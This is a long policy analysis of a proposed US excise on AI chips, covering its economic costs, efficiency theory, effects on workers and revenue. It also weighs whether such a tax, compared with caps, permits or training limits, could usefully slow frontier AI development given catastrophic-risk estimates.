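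The June model put the tariff's cost at about $70 billion a year before any cancellations, and import records support that scale. If imports continued at the pace in Hsiao's figures for the first half of 2026, a 25 percent tariff would cost $72 billion a year, though not all of those processing units went to data centers. The October figures imply a cost of about $140 billion a year, which would require imports to roughly double.

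The 78 percent share is on the high side. CSIS, in a study that CCIA helped fund, cites McKinsey figures in which servers, storage and networking make up about 66 percent of data center costs. It estimates that chips alone make up 54 percent and that the United States imports 60 percent of the chips it uses. On those figures, a 25 percent tariff on chips would add 8.1 percent to data center costs. CSIS reports a much larger burden of $1.4 trillion under a 100 percent tariff, but it seems to have counted every chip as imported. Other estimates of the chip share are higher. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that parts other than chips were at least a quarter to a third of data center costs, which leaves up to three quarters for chips.

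CCIA's import share could also be too low. It uses 80 percent, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range, but cites census figures showing that the United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers. The Next Web considered the calculation's simplicity both a strength and a weakness, since changing any one input changes the result proportionally.

The assumption about pass-through is weaker. CCIA bases it on the concentrated supply chain and the lack of American alternatives. Buyers with no alternative tend to pay more of a tax, but a monopolist facing linear demand passes on only half of a fixed tax per chip. CCIA also reported in its October update that computing inputs are in short supply, and sellers have the most reason to absorb a tax during a shortage. If sellers passed on half the tax, the effective tax would be 7.8 percent.

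CCIA does not show how it arrived at the 10, 40 and 20 percent responses. It argues that independent developers borrow heavily and expect returns of 11 to 19 percent, so higher costs could eliminate their profit. That is plausible, but the only cancelled project it cites, a 600-megawatt one in Abilene, Texas, was cancelled before any such tariff existed.

CCIA's numbers imply that each 1 percent of extra cost reduces investment by 1.28 percent. This is close to the elasticity of 1.3 for computing and communications goods that ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) cites from an earlier study. But the 1.3 figure covers a much wider range of goods than AI servers. A shortage may also limit what companies can buy long before a tax reduces demand by that much.

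CCIA's results for smaller tariffs are also odd. It estimates that a 10 percent tariff, which adds 6.2 percent to costs, would affect 10 percent of investment. That is 1.6 percent of investment for each 1 percent added to costs, a stronger response than to the larger tariff. If fragile projects fail once costs pass a certain threshold, one might expect a weaker response to the smaller tariff.

The next table changes CCIA's October assumptions but keeps its average response of 1.28 percent.

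| Assumption | Effective tax | Investment at risk |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA's October estimate | 15.6% | $900 billion |
| McKinsey's equipment share | 13.1% | $756 billion |
| Half pass-through | 7.8% | $450 billion |
| CSIS's chip and import shares | 8.1% | $467 billion |
| CSIS's shares and half pass-through | 4.1% | $234 billion |

CCIA's count of investment at risk treats a data center that opens in 2032 instead of 2031 the same as one that is never built. Some of this investment might miss the deadline even without a tariff. In June, CCIA cited a report that almost half of the American data centers planned for 2026 already faced delays.

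The estimates for output and jobs are more doubtful. CCIA reasons that each dollar of lost investment removes about 65 cents of direct American output, then multiplies by 1.7 for knock-on effects. This makes sense if the workers and money would otherwise be idle. If electricians and power equipment are scarce, many of them would go to other projects. CCIA also leaves out the effects of the tariff revenue, which could fund other spending or reduce borrowing.

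An excise limited to accelerators would cost data center builders less than the tariff CCIA modeled, even though it would also apply to American-made chips. With accelerators at 30 percent of data center costs, a 25 percent excise would raise those costs by at most 7.5 percent if sellers passed on the full tax. Based on the average response in CCIA's model, that increase would put about $430 billion at risk over the five years, or about $215 billion if sellers absorbed half the tax.

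## Whether to tax an input to production

Almost every buyer of an AI accelerator is a business that uses the chip as an input, meaning a good used to produce something else. The standard advice in public finance is to tax what people consume rather than inputs, because a tax on inputs can push businesses into costlier production methods, so the economy produces less from the same resources.

### The production efficiency theorem

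The advice not to tax inputs to production comes largely from a 1971 theorem. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax everything people buy and sell should not also use taxes to distort how businesses produce. This holds even though its other taxes discourage some buying and working.

To see why, suppose that the best possible tax system left some waste in production. The government could slightly cut the tax on something people buy, such as electricity. People would consume a little more, and the economy could supply the extra by wasting less. Someone would be better off and nobody worse off, so the original system was not the best possible.

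The theorem applies only if businesses take market prices as given, the government can tax every consumer good, and production does not harm consumers directly. Private owners must also keep no pure profits, meaning profits above the normal return on an investment. Diamond and Mirrlees called this last condition critical.

Suppose a game studio can test a new game with AI on a $30,000 chip or pay human testers $32,000 for the same work. Without the tax, it buys the chip. If a 10 percent excise raises the chip's price to $33,000, the studio hires the testers instead. The work then uses $2,000 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished game would have raised money without changing how the studio tested it.

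Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026), in *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation*, derive the same result from a two-stage model. One company makes a material using labor, and another combines the material with more labor to make a final product. Output is highest when an extra hour of work adds as much at either stage. With a 20 percent tax on the material, companies make too little of it, and an extra hour spent making it would add 20 percent more output than an extra hour spent on the final product. The best tax on the material is therefore zero.

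If the studio in the example buys the chip anyway, the $3,000 excise becomes part of the cost of making the game. If the studio recovers that cost from customers, a state with an 8 percent sales tax collects another $240 on the excise. The tax burden also varies arbitrarily between products, because some take far more computing to make than others.

### The steel comparison and a later stage of automation

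In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on AI hardware to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." Steel went into railways, ships and other machines, so a tax on it would have raised the cost of all of them. They expect a tax on AI hardware to slow the productivity growth that would help pay for public services. (Korinek had an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would bear some of a chip tax.)

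Their preferred taxes on AI services would exempt businesses. A chip excise could not exempt business buyers, because that would leave almost nothing to tax.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems come to control most of the economy. In their technical paper, they model an AI system that owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals, in ways that the government cannot tax and that do not benefit people. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI system's capital directly. The best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. With different assumptions about people's preferences and the return on capital, it is about 11 percent.

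This would be an annual tax on all AI capital, including old chips. To compare it with an excise, suppose a chip loses a fifth of its original value each year. A yearly tax of 4 percent of its remaining value would total 12 percent of the purchase price over five years, and a tax of 11 percent would total 33 percent. These totals are similar to the excise rates people discuss today, but the model's reason for them does not yet apply, because people still own the AI companies and can spend the profits.

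### Critics who go further

The economist Brian Albrecht extends the objection in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), arguing that a tax on AI hardware would compound through the supply chain, as when a 10 percent tariff on car parts becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. A tariff can compound this way if parts cross a border several times and are taxed each time, but an excise charged once per chip would not. Even if every later seller added a percentage markup, a 10 percent tax on one input could not raise the final price by more than 10 percent.

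Albrecht's argument about workers is stronger. If investors can easily put their money elsewhere, they respond to a tax on equipment by buying less of it until their return recovers. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. Michel (2026) makes the same argument in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He cites a review which found that 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That estimate seems roughly ten times too high. In a standard model where capital earns 31 percent of national income, about its average share in Michel's data, wages would rise by 0.31 percent.

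The argument also depends on chips making workers more productive. If chips instead replace the testers in the example, a tax on chips raises demand for the testers' work, although other people may be worse off.

Albrecht even considers subsidizing computing. Making chips teaches the industry to make better ones, and cheap computing helps people invent things that neither the chipmaker nor its customer profits from. He doubts that governments could measure these benefits well enough to set a subsidy, and he notes that Nvidia may already capture the gains from its own experience.

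In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (Tax Foundation), Muresianu asks readers to imagine a 19th-century tax designed to slow railroads. He adds that tariffs on machinery and other capital goods slowed American investment and growth in the 1890s. However, the business machines tax did not stop the United States from leading the early computer industry, though it may have slowed some purchases and missed many of the largest computers.

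### Monopoly profits

The theorem's conditions do not hold in the market for AI chips, where a few sellers earn large profits. If a seller absorbs the tax, it loses part of its profit, but buyers do not change what they do.

A tax that a monopoly seller passes on to buyers does more damage than it would in a competitive market. If a chip costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000, a company that would gain $20,000 from it already doesn't buy it, even though that gain far exceeds the cost of making the chip. A tax that raises the price to $33,000 excludes more such buyers. A subsidy would bring the price closer to the cost, but it would also add to the seller's profits. Monopoly profits are therefore a much better reason to tax profits than to tax chips.

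### Harms and displaced workers

The theorem also leaves out harms to people who neither make nor buy the product, which are the usual reason for a corrective tax. Faivre and Cen argue that each AI tax should fit a particular harm, and most of their examples favor taxing something other than chips. Data centers can raise other customers' bills if a utility builds for demand that never arrives. A tax on reserved power capacity would discourage companies from reserving more than they need. Ohio already makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years. A chip excise would neither discourage excess reservations nor make data centers pay for the capacity they reserve. It may be a closer fit for catastrophic risk, which electricity meters can't measure.

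The production efficiency theorem does not fully rule out a compute tax meant to limit job losses. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called such a tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation," in a remark to the Wall Street Journal that Michel quotes. His aim is less automation, whereas the theorem is about raising and redistributing money with as little waste as possible.

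*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives one reason why companies might automate too much. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every company that sells to them. If automating a task costs ten equally affected companies a total of $100 in lost sales, the company that automates loses only $10. A tax of $90 per automated task would make it account for the other $90. That tax depends on which tasks are automated, whereas a chip excise would be the same whether a chip helps design drugs or replaces a call center.

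Korinek and Lockwood describe another argument, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. When redistributing income is costly, a government may do better to discourage technologies that replace workers, even if this reduces efficiency, so that companies develop tools that help workers instead. Jacquet and Lehmann also question the theorem for technologies that change pre-tax pay. A tax on all AI chips would fall both on technologies that replace workers and on those that help them.

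Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, identify when a tax on AI becomes worthwhile. Their model has manual workers and cognitive workers, such as office staff, with whom AI competes more closely. The government wants to share income more evenly, but workers respond to taxes and benefits by changing how much they work.

As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, AI narrows the pay gap between them. This makes redistribution easier, so the model implies that AI should be subsidized. Once AI has lowered cognitive workers' pay so far that they consider manual jobs, more AI widens the gap, and the model implies that AI should be taxed. The paper does not estimate when this will happen or how high the tax should be.

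It is also unclear whether the result applies to chips. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the same three economists classify computing hardware as physical capital, separate from AI software. They expect hardware to earn a growing share of income if AI can do all essential work, because chips are not as easy to copy as software. In that case, taxing hardware and paying everyone an equal share of the revenue would reduce inequality, whereas a tax on AI software would eventually have little effect. But their framework does not measure how much investment the tax would prevent, so it cannot show whether the reduction in inequality justifies the lost investment.

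Even a justified tax might need to be temporary. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites research in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger workers choose their occupations with automation in mind.

### Does the tax code favor machines?

Supporters of AI taxes also argue that the United States taxes labor more heavily than equipment. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated an effective tax rate of about 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) summarizes their conclusion that this difference leads companies to automate some jobs for little benefit, and that tax reform could raise workers' share of income.

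Much of the dispute concerns full expensing, the first-year deduction for the whole cost of equipment. At the 21 percent corporate rate, deducting a $30,000 chip saves $6,300, so the government in effect pays 21 percent of the cost and later takes 21 percent of the income. If the chip earns only its cost plus a normal return, these amounts cancel in present value, and the corporate tax on the investment is zero.

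Michel replies that companies also deduct wages immediately, so expensing treats machines and workers equally. He puts average tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s, and the average federal rate on labor income at 17 percent. But the two sides partly measure different things. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects a tax rate of about 6 percent on new equipment that earns just enough to be worth buying, and about 21 percent on buildings. Dynan and her co-authors put the rate on profits above that level at 28 percent. The 6 percent rate matters most to a company deciding whether to buy one more chip.

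Payroll taxes are the other disputed point. Dynan and her co-authors calculate that abolishing them would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent. Michel argues that workers bear these taxes through lower pay, so they do not make workers more expensive than machines. If he is right, the case that the tax system favors machines over workers is much weaker.

Even if the bias is real, it would justify only a small excise. CBO's 6 percent is a tax on the return on an investment, while an excise applies to the whole price. Suppose a chip earns the same amount each year for five years, and its buyer needs an 8 percent return after tax and bears the whole excise. An excise of about 6 percent would then raise the tax on the return from 6 to 25 percent. A 10 percent excise would raise it to about 35 percent, and a 25 percent excise to about 55 percent.

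A chip excise would also leave other automation equipment untaxed. Albrecht, citing the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, suggests correcting the bias against workers directly before creating a new tax on machines. Restrepo, one of the three economists who estimated the bias, also seems unconvinced by a compute tax. He asked the Wall Street Journal why anyone would want to raise the cost of everything that uses computing.

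### Ending full expensing or taxing excess profits

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed ending full deductions for equipment. If a company had to spread the deduction for a $30,000 chip evenly over five years, starting with the year of purchase, it would lose about $870 at 8 percent interest. That is equivalent to an excise of less than 4 percent.

Ending expensing for all equipment would spare Congress from having to define an AI chip, but it would also make tractors and machine tools more expensive. It would have little immediate effect on AI companies with losses. The government would mostly collect the same tax earlier, so the extra revenue would shrink over time.

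A tax on excess profits does the least damage to production. Suppose a designer earns $20,000 of excess profit on each $30,000 chip after all its costs, including research. A 15 percent tax on that profit raises $3,000, as much as a 10 percent excise. The designer has no reason to change its price, because the price that maximizes its profit before the tax also maximizes it after the tax. A competitor that earns only $2,000 on the same kind of chip would owe at most $300, compared with $3,000 under the excise.

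| | 10 percent chip excise | Ending full expensing | 15 percent tax on excess profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for the example chip | $3,000, or $2,370 after a profitable buyer's deduction | About $870 | $3,000 |
| Who feels it | Buyer, seller or both | Buyer | Seller |
| AI company with losses | Pays more if sellers raise prices | Little immediate effect | Little effect if prices stay the same |
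| Main weakness | Discourages useful chip purchases | Discourages useful purchases of all equipment | Profits are hard to measure and easy to move |

Expensing helps the corporate tax work as a tax on excess profits because it exempts the normal return on investment, so ending it would make a profits tax worse. Korinek and Lockwood explain that the purest tax on excess profits combines full expensing with no deduction for interest. A company that deducts both the cost of equipment and the interest on the loan that paid for it can face a negative tax rate. Limiting interest deductions would remove that subsidy from data centers built with borrowed money, without taxing chips.

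Excess profits are hard to identify. Nvidia's profits today partly reward risky research from years ago, and a company that expects to lose such rewards may take fewer risks. A fair tax would also have to compensate companies whose risky investments failed. Companies can move profits abroad on paper, which Dynan and her co-authors think may be especially easy for digital businesses. An American profits tax would also miss most of what TSMC and the Korean memory makers earn in their home countries.

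These difficulties are the best economic argument for using a chip excise to raise revenue. Hiding a shipment of chips is much harder than shifting profits, and foreign suppliers might bear part of the tax. Korinek and Lockwood find some theoretical support for such a compromise. If a government cannot tell excess profits from normal returns, and cannot tax consumption as much as it would like, the best rate for a single tax on both kinds of income is higher than the best rate on normal returns alone. That supports a modest excise while chips are scarce and sellers absorb much of the tax, but the case weakens as supply grows and buyers pay more of it.

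## Using the tax to slow frontier AI

If an AI developer caused a catastrophe, its owners could lose their investment, but most of the damage would fall on people who had no say in its decisions and no share of its profit. One argument for a chip excise is that it would help correct for this. Frontier developers cannot train models without accelerators, so a tax on accelerators should make them train less, which may be closer to what society would choose.

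### Putting a price on catastrophic risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models society's choice. AI speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of human extinction, and it is worth using as long as

yearly risk × v ≤ yearly growth from AI

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a person's yearly consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI produces growth of 10 percent a year, the break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year.

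If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, how long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. If every doubling is worth the same, they should use AI for 40 years, accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the value of consumption has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner, in one such case after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. At a risk of 2 percent a year, they should stop at once in both cases. Jones made up the two risk figures for illustration. He also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI helps them live longer.

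Jones does not derive a tax, but his figures suggest how large one would be. He values a life at about $10 million, so a 1 percent risk of death costs each person $100,000, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. That is about 140 times the annual rate of worldwide spending on AI chips at the end of 2025. But a year of AI would also give each person about $160,000 of extra consumption over the next 40 years, and developers would collect little of it. A tax that ignored this benefit would stop AI even when continuing is worth the risk in his model. When both the risk and the benefit are counted, the model initially implies no tax at a 1 percent risk and a prohibitive one at 2 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

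*Cognitive Debt* (2026) derives an optimal tax equal to three costs that AI users impose on others, including a higher risk of a systemic crisis. The tax is on AI use, so it gives no rate for chips. Setting it also requires estimating how much each extra unit of AI use adds to the expected loss. Faivre and Cen warn that corrective taxes work poorly when the harm is this hard to estimate.

### A delay of about two months

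If sellers pass on a 25 percent tax in full and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers spend the same total as before and get 20 percent fewer chips. Growth in computing then makes up the shortfall:

delay in years = elasticity × ln(1 + tax rate) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If computing grows fourfold a year, the delay is 0.16 years, or 1.9 months.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a frontier lab's computing currently grows fourfold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training computation at fivefold. For the world's stock of AI chips, the estimates are threefold and 2.5-fold a year.

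| Yearly growth in computing | Delay from a 25% tax, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Tax needed for a one-year delay, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 150% |
| 3-fold | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 200% |
| 4-fold | 1.0 month | 1.9 months | 3.9 months | 300% |
| 5-fold | 0.8 months | 1.7 months | 3.3 months | 400% |

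The tax needed to delay frontier AI by one year depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand for chips. With fourfold annual growth, the tax would have to be 100 percent if the elasticity is 2 and 1,500 percent if it is 0.5.

Most of these estimates probably overstate the delay. If sellers absorb half the tax, the 1.9-month delay shrinks to about one month. Chips are about 30 percent of the cost of a data center, so a 25 percent tax raises the full cost of computing by only 7.5 percent. If buyers respond to that full cost with an elasticity of 1, the delay is 19 days, and a one-year delay would require a tax of 1,000 percent.

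A delay in computing may not delay AI's abilities by the same amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in computing slows after about 2028, the model predicts that agents will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029.

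A tax at a constant rate would not cause delays like that, because it would reduce computing once without changing its growth rate. To cut growth from fourfold to twofold a year at an elasticity of 1, the tax would have to reach 100 percent after one year, 300 percent after two and 700 percent after three.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot keep speeding up its own development without more chips. Gan assumes that better models speed up research. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task. If quadrupling a lab's research computing doubles its research speed, as in his example, a 20 percent cut in computing slows research by about 11 percent. By his equations, this lengthens the period from 18 months to 19.3.

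Even a short delay could be worthwhile. Using Jones's figures, delaying 10 percent annual growth by two months would cost each person about $27,000 over 40 years. Valuing a life at $10 million, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.27 percentage points. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, puts the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent. Someone who accepts that estimate might easily believe that a two-month delay would reduce the risk by enough.

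But the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, halving the danger takes 2.9 months even if a lab puts all its computing into safety research. A chip tax does not shift any computing to that research.

### Algorithms, races and foreign data centers

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that pace, algorithmic progress would offset a 25 percent rise in the cost of computing in about two months. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, which would offset the same rise in about a month. Because Epoch's estimate measures the cost of matching scores that earlier models had already reached, it shows that a tax could not keep existing abilities expensive for long, but it is weaker evidence about the frontier.

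The tax could also speed up or slow down improvements in algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export controls pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency. DeepSeek, for example, built models that use only part of their network for each piece of text. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a tax could also slow this work. It is unclear which effect would be larger, although a 25 percent tax would put much less pressure on developers than losing access to the best chips.

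Some developers may pay almost any price for chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Based on the cost shares in Cottier and colleagues' study, a 25 percent tax would add about $55 million to a $500 million run. The extra cost is unlikely to stop a developer already planning to spend at least twice as much on its next model. The tax would matter more if investors lost confidence and developers struggled to raise money.

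Competition makes developers harder to deter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor, whoever caused it. Raising the risk does not stop the race, since a developer that drops out is still exposed to what its rivals build. Unlike that risk, a tax is something a developer can avoid by dropping out, but it would have to be large compared with the value of winning to deter developers.

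An American tax also would not cover chips installed abroad. A 300 percent tax would add $90,000 to a $30,000 chip, so an American company would have a strong reason to train the same model in Malaysia.

Foreign rivals may be a smaller problem than they seem. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project proposal, that slowing American labs would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy or steal. Gan (2026) similarly finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a leader that pauses stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests, because its rivals have less and less to learn from it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A two-month delay would use little of that time.

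Several countries could levy the tax together. Gan finds that growth in computing weakens an agreement to pause, because a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner and others have less time to respond. A shared tax that rose fast enough to slow that growth might help an agreement last.

### Harmless uses and careful developers

The tax applies to every chip, whatever its owner does with it. In Gan's scenario, a frontier lab uses half its computing for research into stronger models, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. A 20 percent cut in computing, spread evenly, would reduce the computing for safety research by the same proportion as for the research it is meant to keep up with.

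The drop in chip purchases would probably come mostly from buyers other than frontier developers, because they have less reason to pay the higher price. Suppose frontier developers buy half of all chips and have a price elasticity of demand of 0.2, while everyone else has an elasticity of 1.5. A 25 percent tax would reduce the developers' purchases by about 4 percent and everyone else's by about 28 percent.

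Running a model can also be dangerous. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. That gives some reason to tax the chips that run models, but an attacker may need very few of them.

A careful developer would also pay the same tax per chip as a reckless one. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. A tax on chips gives developers no reason to be more careful at any of these steps.

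### When a cap is safer than a price

A tax fixes the extra cost of a chip and lets buyers decide how many to buy. A cap fixes the number of chips and lets the price adjust. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two for a government that is unsure what it will cost companies to cut back. His formula is:

expected advantage of a tax = σ² × (C − B) ÷ (2 × C²)

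C measures how quickly each further cut becomes more costly, B measures how quickly the harm avoided by each further cut shrinks, and σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating the cost. The tax is better if C is larger than B. If harm rises sharply past some threshold, B is very large near that threshold, so the cap is better.

Suppose a country can safely add 1 million chips a year, and buyers want 1.25 million at the untaxed price of $30,000. A government that expects a demand elasticity of 1 sets a 25 percent tax. The table shows what happens at other elasticities, and what permits would cost if the government instead sold them for exactly 1 million chips.

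| Actual elasticity | Chips bought under the tax | Price of a permit under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 million | $16,900 |
| 1 | 1 million | $7,500 |
| 2 | 0.8 million | $3,500 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the tax is too weak to keep the country from passing the danger point. Under the cap, misjudging the elasticity costs buyers money but does not increase the danger.

Economists often prefer a price on carbon dioxide to a cap because one year's emissions add little to the total in the atmosphere, so overshooting for a year does little harm. That argument is weaker for AI chips, because when the stock triples in a year, two thirds of it is new.

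However, if a dangerous threshold exists, it probably depends on what AI can do rather than on how many chips a country has. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, a million chips next year can do the training work that takes 3.5 million today. A fixed cap on chips, like a fixed tax, would soon be too weak.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also favors caps, but for different reasons. In its model, a developer learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding it and by waiting, and cannot undo an expansion. The developer cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success, and the regulator doesn't know exactly what the developer wants or knows. The policy that does best in the worst case is a hard limit on how far the developer can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A developer that expands more slowly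 than the limit allows is waiting for information, which also protects the public. How much a tax slows the developer, by contrast, depends on preferences the regulator cannot see.

The speed limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But this result assumes the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit.

### Quotas, permits and limits on capability

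| Policy | What it fixes | What the government must measure | Effect on harmless uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip excise | Tax per chip or per dollar | Chip sales and prices | Raises their cost |
| Chip quota | Number of new chips | Chip sales | Leaves fewer chips for them |
| Tradable computing permits | Total computation | Each company's computation | Raises their cost |
| Limit on training runs | Size of the largest run | Computation in each large run | Small |
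| Limit on capability growth | Pace of improvement | Test results, including for unreleased models | Small |

A chip quota that companies cannot trade lets the government hold back a particular developer, but officials have to decide who gets the chips. If companies can trade permits, officials don't have to make that decision. The permits would go to whoever would pay the most, probably the frontier developers, so a cap on all computing would restrict harmless uses first.

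Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits to make AI more efficient and reduce its emissions, and they describe two common ways to give permits away. Under grandfathering, each company receives permits for a share of its past computing use. If that share were 90 percent, companies wanted four times as much computing as the year before, and the price elasticity of demand were 1, permits would cost over three times as much as the computing. New companies would have to buy all their permits from established ones. Under benchmarking, a company's permits rise with its output, which avoids driving companies abroad but sets no firm limit on total computing. To slow frontier AI, the total number of permits would have to be fixed, and the government could auction them to raise the same money as a tax.

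A limit on training runs affects almost no one outside the frontier. But it constrains capabilities less as algorithms improve, and developers can still make a model more capable after its main training run.

Lifland and colleagues would regulate how developers divide their computing. In their example, a lab must use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building stronger models. The lab would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so auditors would not need to judge what counts as safety research. In Gan's model, cutting the share for stronger models from 50 to 5 percent would extend the 18-month period to about 33 months, compared with 19.3 months under the tax. Lifland and colleagues also propose a pause, a rule that labs do AI research only with models at least nine months old, and a limit of 1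 percent per month on the existential risk each company poses.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, comes closest to these ideas. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Chips are one such input, so CAISI could presumably limit computing. It could also require enough human oversight to prevent AI from running AI research on its own. The bill includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

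The draft targets frontier development much more directly than a chip tax does. But apart from emergency powers to halt dangerous models, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If developers' computing power grew fourfold each year, they would have eight times as much by then.

### What a tax can do that a cap cannot

Supporters of a tax can reply that Congress could start with a low rate and raise it if AI became more dangerous. Raising the rate would be easier than building a licensing system in an emergency, since companies would already be filing returns. But the rate would have to rise very fast to slow growth, and buyers would stock up before each increase they expected.

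The tax returns would also give the government data on who buys chips. Officials could use it to find data centers large enough for frontier training, and any later cap or international agreement would need similar records. Since a chip can move after its first sale, the law would have to require owners to report transfers. The data is a good reason to register chips but a weak reason to set a high tax rate, because a tax of $1 per chip would provide the same information.

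The strongest argument for the tax is that officials need less judgment to run it. Faivre and Cen note that a tax can put a price on a measurable activity without setting technical rules for AI systems. A tax office can count chips, whereas a regulator enforcing a 1 percent limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe has to judge how likely a model is to cause one. Lifland and colleagues consider such a limit the best rule in principle, but concede that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it. Congress would still have to judge the danger when it set the tax rate, and a developer that disagreed could pay the tax and continue its work.

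## How much it would raise and how the money could be spent

A 10 percent US excise on AI chips would raise roughly $22 billion a year at late-2026 sales levels. It would also reduce income and payroll tax receipts, leaving a net gain of about $16 billion. That is far more than anyone now spends on AI safety research, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of supporting millions of people if AI put them out of work.

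### From chip sales to tax revenue

Chip companies report revenue for broader categories than accelerators. NVIDIA had $107.6 billion of data center revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25, but this includes networking equipment and general-purpose processors. AMD's $8.5 billion of data center revenue includes a fast-growing business in ordinary server processors (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for about the same three months, some of it from networking chips (24/7 Wall St., *Broadcom Q3 2026*, 2026). The accelerator shares in the table are rough assumptions.

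| Company | Quarterly revenue | Assumed accelerator share | Accelerator sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion | 75% | $81 billion |
| Broadcom | $21.7 billion | 70% | $15 billion |
| AMD | $8.5 billion | 35% | $3 billion |
| Total | $137.8 billion | 72% | $99 billion |

This comes to about $400 billion a year worldwide, excluding Amazon's Trainium and the chips that Marvell and MediaTek help design, because their sales are hard to separate out. Epoch AI's estimate of $60 billion for the last quarter of 2025 gives a similar result if spending has since grown at the 110 percent annual rate of Nvidia's data center business, which would put it at about $110 billion a quarter now.

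A US tax would apply only to chips installed in the United States. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, but they keep some of it abroad. If 60 percent of new accelerators go to American data centers, the tax base would be about $240 billion a year.

If sellers pass on the whole tax, buyers will purchase fewer chips. With an elasticity of demand of 1, they would spend the same $240 billion as before, including the tax. A 25 percent tax would then raise $48 billion and leave sellers with $192 billion. It would also raise $48 billion if supply were fixed and sellers absorbed the whole tax, because buyers would again spend $240 billion in total. The estimate therefore doesn't depend much on which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

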